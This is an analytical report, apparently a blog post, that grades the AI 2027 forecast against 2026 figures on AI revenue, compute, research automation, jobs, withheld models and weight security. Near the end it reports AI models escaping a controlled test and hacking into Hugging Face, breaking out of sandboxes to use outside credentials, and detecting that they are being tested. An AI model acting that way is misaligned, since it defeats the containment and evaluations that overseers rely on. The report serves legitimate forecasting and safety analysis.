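| Growth in that spending, 2026 | 1.5-fold | 1.77-fold (four big technology companies) | Company plans | 1.4, including non-AI spending |
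| Largest training run, February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5 | Authors' guess, AI Futures Project | Near 0 if the guess is right |
| Largest training run, end of 2026 | Approaching 2 × 10²⁸ operations | Unknown | None | Impossible to score |

### How far ahead revenue is

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's revenue run rate for September near $70 billion. Ten days later, Reuters and Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) put it at almost $50 billion. Accounts of the error differ. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says investors started from August's figure of $40 billion and applied the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. Reuters' source says the gap came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting.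 According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

The third-quarter results support the lower figure. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is less than OpenAI's two-month average for the previous quarter. A run rate of $50 billion would leave a plausible $2.9 billion for each of those months.

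The same check makes Anthropic's position look less spectacular than its summer run rate did. A run rate of $65 billion a year is $16.3 billion a quarter, and third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. Unless the run rate includes something that the accounts don't, sales grew only a little in August and September. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from over 140% to around 47%. Reuters' sources expected a run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026, which would require $8.3 billion of revenue in December. The S-1 left the space for a run rate blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

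Anthropic still needs only about $12 billion in the fourth quarter to pass Dean's $45 billion for the year. Differences in accounting don't change that. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, then pays those companies about 16% of them. These sales made up half its revenue in 2025, so subtracting the payments would lower the total by about 8%. OpenAI's figures understate its sales. They exclude sales through partners such as Amazon, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that before 2026 OpenAI booked only a fifth of what Microsoft's customers paid for products built on OpenAI's models.

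The choice of company matters more. AI 2027 follows a single leader, and OpenAI led on revenue until Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. Scoring whichever company is ahead is least favourable to critics who expect slower progress, since a forecaster can't know in advance which company will lead. Using the two companies' combined revenue avoids this problem. It rose from $18.2 billion in the second quarter to $27 billion in the third, a pace of nearly fivefold a year, compared with the roughly threefold growth Dean expected.

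### Valuation

In February the authors scored valuation at 44% of the scenario's pace, but by spring Lifland considered it about on trend, as he wrote in a discussion at Second Thoughts. The result for November depends on which shares one counts. At Anthropic's closing price, its existing shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised to employees and others. Private funding rounds usually count the promised shares too, so $1.8 trillion is the better comparison with OpenAI's earlier valuations. The target is also uncertain, because in February the authors gave $2.5 trillion for 2026, and Lifland later read $3 trillion off the scenario for December.

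Valuation is a poor gauge of AI progress over weeks or months. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, slightly ahead of the pace in AI 2027. After share prices fell sharply on 5 November, some considered $1.1 trillion, a pace ratio of 0.67. No change in the models explains a swing that large. At the same time, the research firm New Constructs valued the company at $150 billion, half of OpenAI's value at the start of the scenario.

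### Chips, power and construction

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and OpenAI significantly more, which leaves OpenAI with between 1 and 3 million. The scenario's text gives its leading company 2.5 million. Dean's supplement implies an average of only about 1.6 million from July 2025 to February 2026, and OpenAI was probably on schedule by that measure.

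Power estimates add little information, because people mostly calculate them from chip counts. Dean assumes 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025, so 2.5 million would need about 1.9 gigawatts, close to the scenario's 2 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner's forecast of gigawatt clusters in 2026 was roughly on schedule, but the sizes of the largest data centres don't settle whether AI 2027's figure was right, because its 2 gigawatts are spread across several campuses that work as one. Nobody can check AI 2027's statement that the leading company had spent $100 billion on these campuses, because cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

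Those cloud companies spent more in 2025 than they had announced. When Dean wrote, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced $320 billion of capital spending for the year. They now plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a 77% rise, which implies that they spent about $410 billion in 2025. Dean expected 57% of their announced spending to go on AI servers. If that share still holds, the four companies are spending over $410 billion on AI servers in 2026, not counting buildings, power equipment or anyone else's purchases. That makes his figure of $600 billion for the whole world look attainable.

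His figure for 2027 is $1 trillion. S&P Global, which may be counting a narrower set of products, expects suppliers' annual revenue to reach $1.2 trillion only in 2030.

### Training runs

In the scenario, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 using 200 times as many operations as GPT-4, and Agent-2 has used 1,000 times as many as GPT-4 by March 2027. In February 2026, the authors' best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were extremely unsure.

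The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its new flagship in August 2025. It was probably a further-trained version of the model underneath GPT-4o, from May 2024. If so, OpenAI got a better model from a smaller run than GPT-4.5's by using more compute in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Dean had expected this shift, but later and on top of a much larger model. In his forecast, pretraining takes half of training compute in 2025 and 40% in 2026, then falls to 10% or less in 2027.

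GPT-5 improved on earlier models without a larger training run, so the missed prediction doesn't mean that capabilities were late. But it does remove a reason for confidence, because the supply of chips is much easier to extrapolate than the gains from new training methods. Those gains may also slow down, as Kokotajlo expects, once companies can't expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Companies would then have to return to larger runs, for which they have been buying chips all along.

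The training compute of closed 2026 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is mostly unknown, and chip counts give only a rough idea of what was possible. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1 to 3 million H100s. If it had used 40% of them for a single seven-month run, as the leading company does for Agent-1 in the scenario, the run would have totaled 2.5 to 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run the size of Agent-1's was possible in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI attempted one.

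### Why revenue outran capabilities

The modest revenue forecast is part of the explanation. Dean predicted that growth would slow every year. Even so, FutureSearch, which worked on the revenue projections, found that the leading company would become the fastest ever to go from $1 billion to $100 billion. Other forecasters were even more cautious, and in a survey about 2025 they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A pace ratio above 1 can come from a low forecast as well as from fast progress.

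Customers also pay for tools that are far from replacing anyone. Dean expected growth to come from "drop in remote workers", but much of Anthropic's has come from Claude Code, which programmers supervise. If an agent costs $5 per attempt, fails one time in three and saves $100 of an engineer's time when it succeeds, it is worth about $62 per attempt on average, less the cost of checking its work. A company would buy many attempts at that average value. It would still be far from preferring the agent to its engineers, which is the scenario's test for an Automated Coder, because the agent couldn't do their whole job.

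Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so an agent that works for hours brings in more revenue than a chatbot that answers a question. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Kahawatungu also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Wide adoption and heavier use both contributed to revenue growth, though the five largest customers still bring in a quarter of the revenue.

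Anthropic also earned more revenue per dollar of compute than Dean assumed. The scenario's leading company earns $45 billion in 2026 on compute costs of $40 billion, or $1.13 per dollar. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year on compute costs of $8.9 billion, or $1.82 per dollar. At that rate, it could match the scenario's $45 billion with about $25 billion of compute.

### What revenue and spending are evidence of

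Kokotajlo argued in the Second Thoughts discussion that revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". The blog's author agreed that the sums were enormous for such a young technology, but thought they were small for AIs as capable as the benchmark scores implied. Both points hold. Revenue shows that people get real work out of AI, which benchmark scores can't, but its small size relative to those scores also suggests that much of the measured ability is hard to use.

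When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than usage. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and says usage rose as a result. If a company halves its price and usage triples, revenue rises by only half. Revenue can also move between rivals without any change in what AI can do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of Astra.

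These sales figures don't measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and the scenario's 2027 events depend on that speedup. AI companies could earn all the revenue Dean predicted by selling coding tools while their own research sped up only slightly.

Spending is evidence of what companies expect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would take about 45 years to use up at the early 2026 rate, so Anthropic plainly expects to grow a great deal. He also reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of its business plan. AI 2027 rests on the same premise, so investors who believe it have a reason to pay for chips and shares, and those purchases then appear to confirm it. Nobody has shown that AI 2027 itself led to much investment, but Aschenbrenner raised a fund based on a similar forecast.

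Suppliers' investments in their own customers weaken the signal further. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. Some of that money returns to the investors as orders for chips and cloud services. Falling share prices that autumn reflected doubts about whether the spending would pay off. Even if it doesn't, the data centres will exist, and a company that wants to run far more experiments in 2027 will have the chips.

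## Coding agents, AI research and jobs in 2026 against the scenario

In AI 2027, coding agents bring in money in 2026, speed up the leading company's research by 50%, unsettle the job market for junior programmers and help provoke a protest in Washington. By December 2026, events had mostly moved in the direction the scenario described, though research sped up later than it predicted and young programmers ran into trouble sooner.

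| Claim in AI 2027 | Date in the story | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the leading company's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | Early 2026 | Late, probably by several months |
| Agents resemble a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management | Early 2026 | On time |
| Every researcher at the leading company manages a team of AIs | January 2027 | Early for many researchers |
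| A model ten times cheaper than Agent-1 spreads | Late 2026 | Not yet gradable |
| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Late 2026 | Early, with the cause in dispute |
| People who can manage teams of AIs earn a fortune | Late 2026 | Not yet gradable |
| Many people fear that AI will take their jobs | Late 2026 | Early among investors |
| AI becomes a prominent public issue | During 2026 | Late, on one doubtful survey |
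| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Not yet gradable |
| The stock market rises 30% over the year | End of 2026 | Not yet gradable |

### Research at one and a half times the speed

In the early 2026 chapter of AI 2027, OpenBrain makes "algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants". AI 2027 includes the time experiments take to run in this measure, so a company can't reach a 50% speedup just by writing code faster. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress.

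Estimates of the actual speed-up at the start of 2026 were well below 1.5. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a speed-up of about 1.1. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

By August the companies' own estimates were higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast, which could mean a speed-up of either 1.3 or 1.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an estimate for October that was higher than was likely even under Kokotajlo's August model, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up therefore probably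 reached 1.5 between the summer and October.

### What the companies say about their own automation

Most other figures on the share of research done by AI come from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that figure and explains why it is a poor guide to speed. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the limit. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that aren't sped up.

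In September Anthropic published an index that covers research and engineering more broadly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company compiled the index, a prototype, from internal work records, including Slack messages. The index rates each kind of work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement.

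Levels 3 and 4 are the important ones for now. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated or led on more than 90%, and had not reached level 5 in any of the areas measured.

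The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in Claude. If a lot of work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved much of it up to that level. Rating work at level 4 also takes judgement, since a rater has to decide whether AI did "most" of a task or only "large chunks" of it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

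Even if Claude does lead 26% of the work, research could still be going less than twice as fast as before. Suppose the work Claude leads now takes a tenth of the time it used to, the 64% on which Claude collaborates takes two-thirds of the time, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. All the work together then takes 0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.67 + 0.10 = 0.55 of the original time, which makes the staff about 1.8 times as fast. Research would speed up by less than that, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

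Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It uses "research intern" to mean an AI that can do clearly specified research work when people direct it, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

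That definition gives no success rate, and "including" means the system needs to manage only some of the longer tasks. OpenAI chose the goal and judged whether it had met it. The announcement is still evidence of useful agents, but Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

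### What researchers delegate to agents

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation now put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June, they put in less effort than the people did. More researchers are also running four or more agents at once. This is close to the scenario's picture of each researcher as the "manager" of an AI "team", and it comes some months before the scenario's date of January 2027.

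By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using over $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000, roughly the cost of hiring someone. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. In the scenario's mid-2025 chapter, the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. OpenAI pays less than its customers do for the same computing power, so its researchers may use agents for work where an outside company would find them too expensive.

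None of this shows how much of the agents' work was worth keeping. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also given its researchers more computing power, which would have raised the number even without better agents. The company expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest.

Agents also remain much better at carrying out work than at choosing it. OpenAI found that they rarely did high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the stages of an employee's career. A new engineer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude does well when someone else has specified the experiment, but is still far behind when it has to choose the goal.

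That is close to the scenario's description of Agent-1, which solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple tasks that take many steps. AI 2027 likens it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on AI companies' internal work are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and the gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

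Outside the laboratories, the best available counts measure coding agents' activity. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million public contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to coding agents, 77% of them to Claude Code. However, the count mixes commits (saved changes to a program) with pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes). Replit's agent saves a commit after each prompt, whereas OpenAI's Codex gets credit only for pull requests, so one agent can score far higher than another for building the same program. The Next Web puts Claude Code's share of all public commits at 4.5%, but even an accurate share of commits doesn't show how many finished, useful programs resulted.

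The scenario's cheaper model, Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and "blows the competition out of the water", is also hard to grade. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an average fall of about 50 times a year in the price of a given level of AI ability. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes seven months, roughly the time between the two models' releases in the story. The price cut therefore extends a known trend, and grading it would require agreement on which real model corresponds to Agent-1. The prediction that one company again moves well ahead of its rivals is more distinctive. Claude Code's lead on GitHub supports it for coding tools, though the same doubts about the count apply.

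### Junior programmers

In the scenario's version of late 2026, AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and "the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil". AI has begun to take jobs but has also created some, and people who can manage and check teams of AIs "are making a killing".

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), three Stanford researchers, looked for such effects in monthly payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, so the fall was well under way a year before the scenario's date. They found a similar pattern in customer service.

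It is less clear that AI caused the fall among the youngest workers. In late 2022 ChatGPT had only just appeared, and agents that could do a junior engineer's tasks were still years away. Platformer, a technology newsletter, lists other causes that economists have suggested for slow hiring, including higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. AI would reduce the number of employees in their early twenties, but a hiring freeze for any other reason would soon do the same, because the existing ones get older and nobody replaces them.

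Unemployment figures suggest a gradual change. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed in early 2026, up from 4% three years earlier. This is the hardest job market for graduates in years, but SIEPR finds AI's effects more nuanced than talk of an imminent "AI jobs apocalypse" implies. The 5.6% rate covers graduates in every subject, so it could hide a severe problem among programmers.

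Demand for software engineers as a whole has grown. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the trading firm Citadel Securities had cited an 11% rise in that demand over the past year to argue against a widely shared essay by Citrini about the damage AI could do to white-collar work. Platformer later reported that US software job postings had risen 15% since Claude Code launched in February 2025, with senior roles making up 71% of the increase.

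Platformer concludes from this that employers are giving entry-level work to AI, but that doesn't follow from the numbers. If postings rose from 100 to 115, about 11 of the additional ones were senior and about 4 were not, so employers were advertising more jobs below senior level too. The share of postings below senior level fell only if senior roles made up less than 71% of postings before the increase.

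Demand for engineers can grow while employment among the youngest falls, and the two trends together look much like the scenario. The prediction that junior engineers would struggle was right, even if AI turns out to be only one cause. Checking the claim that people who manage AIs are earning a great deal requires data on pay, which job postings don't provide.

### Fear and protest

In the scenario, public opinion moves from "maybe the hype will blow over" to "guess this is the next big thing" by late 2026, and many people fear for their jobs. Investors were worried well before then. In February, Fortune described Wall Street trying to "talk the market off the ledge" after the Citrini essay. But investors' worry doesn't show what the public thought, and the doubtful survey in the August regrade showed no rise in AI's prominence as a public issue.

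AI 2027 includes a protest of 10,000 people as an illustrative detail, and a crowd half or twice that size would make little difference to the forecast. It is too soon to mark the protest wrong because the year isn't over. The 30% rise in the stock market is a more precise claim, but checking it also requires a final figure for the year.

### The sceptics' predictions

Critics of AI 2027 rarely published forecasts that others could check. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he wanted to be able to gloat at Christmas 2027 and thought it wouldn't count unless he had made his predictions publicly. They run to the end of that year, so for now most can only be judged as on track or off track.

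| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AIs can work unsupervised for much longer, especially on simple, well-specified tasks | Early |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau | Not yet gradable, but failing so far |
| AI doesn't substantially speed up software projects | Not yet gradable, but doubtful at AI companies |
| AI hasn't fully automated AI research | Not yet gradable, but holding so far |
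| AI hasn't taken many jobs, except in a few fields | Not yet gradable, but holding so far |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Wrong |

The last prediction failed when OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The prediction of a plateau was central to his argument. He distinguishes shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the mind makes new and useful connections. He argues that the design of language models suits only shallow thinking, so they will stop improving at much of what matters. By September 2026, leading companies were publishing measures of how fast AI was improving and discussing whether to slow it down. They would have little reason to do either if they thought AI had reached a plateau.

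His distinction has held up better than his forecast of a plateau. Agents improved most on tasks that someone else had defined, and remained poor at deciding what was worth doing. But AI 2027 also includes this weakness, since research taste is still hard to train into its AIs after they have taken over all coding, so the weakness doesn't favour either forecast yet. The two forecasts differ over whether more training will fix it in 2027.

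Lunt estimated that AI improved his own programming productivity by less than 25%, and thought that people who reported more were mistaken. He may have been right about 2025, when METR's trial found that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. His view is much harder to believe of AI companies in late 2026. Redwood Research's Greenblatt, who doubted Anthropic's early date but was not sceptical of AI in general, expected research engineering inside those companies to go about twice as fast by early 2027. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speedup had already reached 2x by August, so if he is right, it came a few months earlier than Greenblatt forecast.

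## What the laboratories released, withheld and protected, 2025–2026

In AI 2027 the leading company, OpenBrain, becomes secretive in stages. It starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In early 2026 it releases Agent-1 to the public once competitors have caught up with its previous model. In January 2027 it withholds Agent-2, mainly because it wants to use the model for AI research. The scenario puts quotation marks around "responsibly" when it describes this decision. Only about 200 employees, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. China steals the model in February 2027.

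The most dramatic of these events are still ahead in December 2026, but people can check whether real companies have been moving in the same direction and for the same reasons.

### The size of the lead

GPT-4 had the highest score of any public model on Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

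That figure makes the race look more open than it was, because Epoch AI counts models, not companies. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini at the top in December 2024, and the two models kept OpenAI in first place for 194 days. Three more OpenAI models held first place from June to November 2025. By the same scores, OpenAI also led almost without a break from December 2025 to June 2026. Any rise in score also counts as a change at the top, even one well within the margin of error.

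AI 2027 gives a range for how long OpenBrain's rivals need to catch up. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took 15 weeks to match GPT-5. Anthropic took eight weeks to match GPT-5.2 Pro, twelve to match GPT-5.4 Pro and seven to come within half a point of GPT-5.5 Pro. These delays run from about one and a half to three and a half months. Most are below the scenario's range, and the longest is near the bottom of it. The scenario puts the rivals too far behind, though judging by the seven-week figure alone would overstate the error.

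All of this covers only public models. Epoch AI has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already sharing with selected organisations in April 2026, so Anthropic may have had the strongest model that spring while OpenAI led the ranking. Nobody outside the companies can compare all their internal models, so a larger hidden lead is possible.

AI 2027's forecast for China did better. It puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. The forecast was a sensible extension of the existing gap more than a bold prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that release dates understate the real gap, since an American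 company may have had a model for months before releasing it.

### Models held back

Mythos Preview at first seems like a real-world counterpart to Agent-2. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations from April. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos restricted because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

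Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. Programs called classifiers block requests for most biology research and for high-risk hacking work, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. Another Claude model answers those requests instead. Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos.

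So the public waited about two months and then got most of the model's capabilities, whereas in the scenario the public gets no access to Agent-2.

The arrangement also suggests that Anthropic restricts Mythos because its hacking abilities are dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Cost is a less convincing reason, because the two versions have the same price and the same underlying model, so keeping customers off Mythos saves little or nothing in running costs. Anthropic also does not appear to be keeping the hacking abilities for its own use. It offers them to outside security teams, and Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox. Cost is harder to rule out as part of the reason for the limited preview in April, when there was no public version and a company short of chips might have wanted to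 delay one.

OpenAI has likewise set up separate access tiers for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. AI 2027 predicted that companies and governments would worry about the best models' hacking skills, but not that companies would respond by selling the same model with different levels of restriction.

Anthropic's internal models are a closer match for Agent-2. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), the company disclosed an unreleased model stronger than Mythos 5 in an August risk report. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express's account of METR's November report. METR still described all three as unreleased on 5 November, at least three months after Model 2 finished training. Anthropic's staff were using the most capable internal model for their own work.

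| Model | Who could use it | Likeliest reason for holding it back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 150 organisations | Safety, perhaps with cost |
| Mythos 5 and its successors, from June 2026 | Approved organisations, while everyone could use Fable | Safety |
| Model 2, from July 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Advantage or ordinary preparation for release |
| Model 4, from September or October 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Too recent to judge |
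| Agent-2 in the scenario, January 2027 | About 250 employees and officials | Advantage, with safety as the public reason |

In February companies still seemed to release their best models within a month or two of having them. By November Anthropic no longer did. AI 2027 predicted a change in this direction, but slightly later.

The motive is less certain. A new model needs further training and safety tests before release, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say often takes a few months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report. If these grew out of Model 2, the delay may have been only preparation for release. Keeping a finished, tested model for its own researchers only would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic wanted an advantage.

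Competition discourages companies from withholding models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 to itself because its rivals are far behind, and it releases a smaller version of Agent-3 when they start to catch up. A real company whose rivals are two or three months behind would lose customers by waiting. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for coding, finance and science, whereas OpenBrain concentrates on AI research and treats products as secondary. Narrower leads and a wider range of customers are both reasons to expect real companies to release more than OpenBrain does.

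A company can have an advantage over the public even with a model it sells. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, says that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The number is a rough guess, but a laboratory that can run thousands of agents on one research problem gets more from a model than a customer who runs two, so release dates don't fully show how far ahead the company is.

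### What the companies published

Real companies have told the public more than OpenBrain does, including things that reflect badly on them. With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the AI. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tests. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39%. Anthropic also disclosed that its new models suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

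Some of the published data concern the automation of research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The assumption about quality is a large one, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Outsiders could debate this only because Anthropic had released the figure.

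Companies have also let outsiders examine models that the public couldn't use. For a report it published in May, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no control over the rest of what it wrote. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for such assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

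In the scenario, OpenBrain gives outside evaluators one week with its small public model before release. It tells Britain's AI safety institute nothing about its stronger models, because its promise to share models before "deployment" covers only public releases. METR got much better access in 2026, but that access was voluntary, so a company could withdraw it in 2027.

Outside review matters because readers can't check most of the evidence behind a company's published conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It then found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a problem readers couldn't have spotted from the published report alone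 (METR, 2026). It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which readers could have noticed without access to the internal material.

By November Anthropic was more protective. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report, telling critics that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

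McCandlish's second reason is very close to a prediction in one of AI 2027's footnotes. Safety researchers had long worried that a company would use AI to speed up its research in private, leaving outsiders unable to keep up. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected OpenBrain to justify such secrecy by citing the danger of the technology. McCandlish gave his reason two months before the date on which OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the story. It may also be a good reason, since a published method for speeding up AI research would help every competitor.

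Anthropic disclosed that its research was speeding up but withheld the details of how. It had disclosed Model 2 in August and let METR publish its overall conclusions in November, whereas in AI 2027, OpenBrain hides its capabilities from the public. AI 2027 predicted the argument for secrecy more accurately than how much would be kept secret.

### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures how well a company protects its weights on a five-level scale adapted from the research organisation RAND. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, and a company reaches it if it has a 95% chance of stopping such an attacker from stealing its best model's weights in under two months.

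| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, mainly because about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at level 3. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches level 3 by mid-2026, which is still not enough to stop China.

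He thinks the main step to level 3 is to restrict fast internet connections out of data centres. He assumes that a thief must copy about 2 terabytes. Spread over a month, that takes only 6 megabits a second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream, which could easily go unnoticed in a busy data centre's traffic. A tight limit on outgoing data slows the theft and gives the company more time to catch it.

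Selling a model widely makes its weights harder to protect. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies whose clouds offer Fable 5.2. That probably puts copies of the weights in more places, all of which have to send answers to customers.

Outsiders can't easily verify a security level that a company announces, because the level is a probability of stopping attacks that mostly haven't happened. A list of safeguards can't establish that this probability is 95%. The theft that AI 2027 predicts is also still two months away. Even in that scenario, the company reports the theft to the White House but not to the public, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that a company's weights were safe.

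Anthropic has complained publicly about another kind of copying, which it calls illicit distillation. Someone trains a model on another model's answers. This requires only user access to the model being copied, and Dean's levels don't measure protection against it. Distillation could help a rival catch up, as the theft of weights does in AI 2027, but it doesn't supply the weights, so it doesn't fulfil that prediction.

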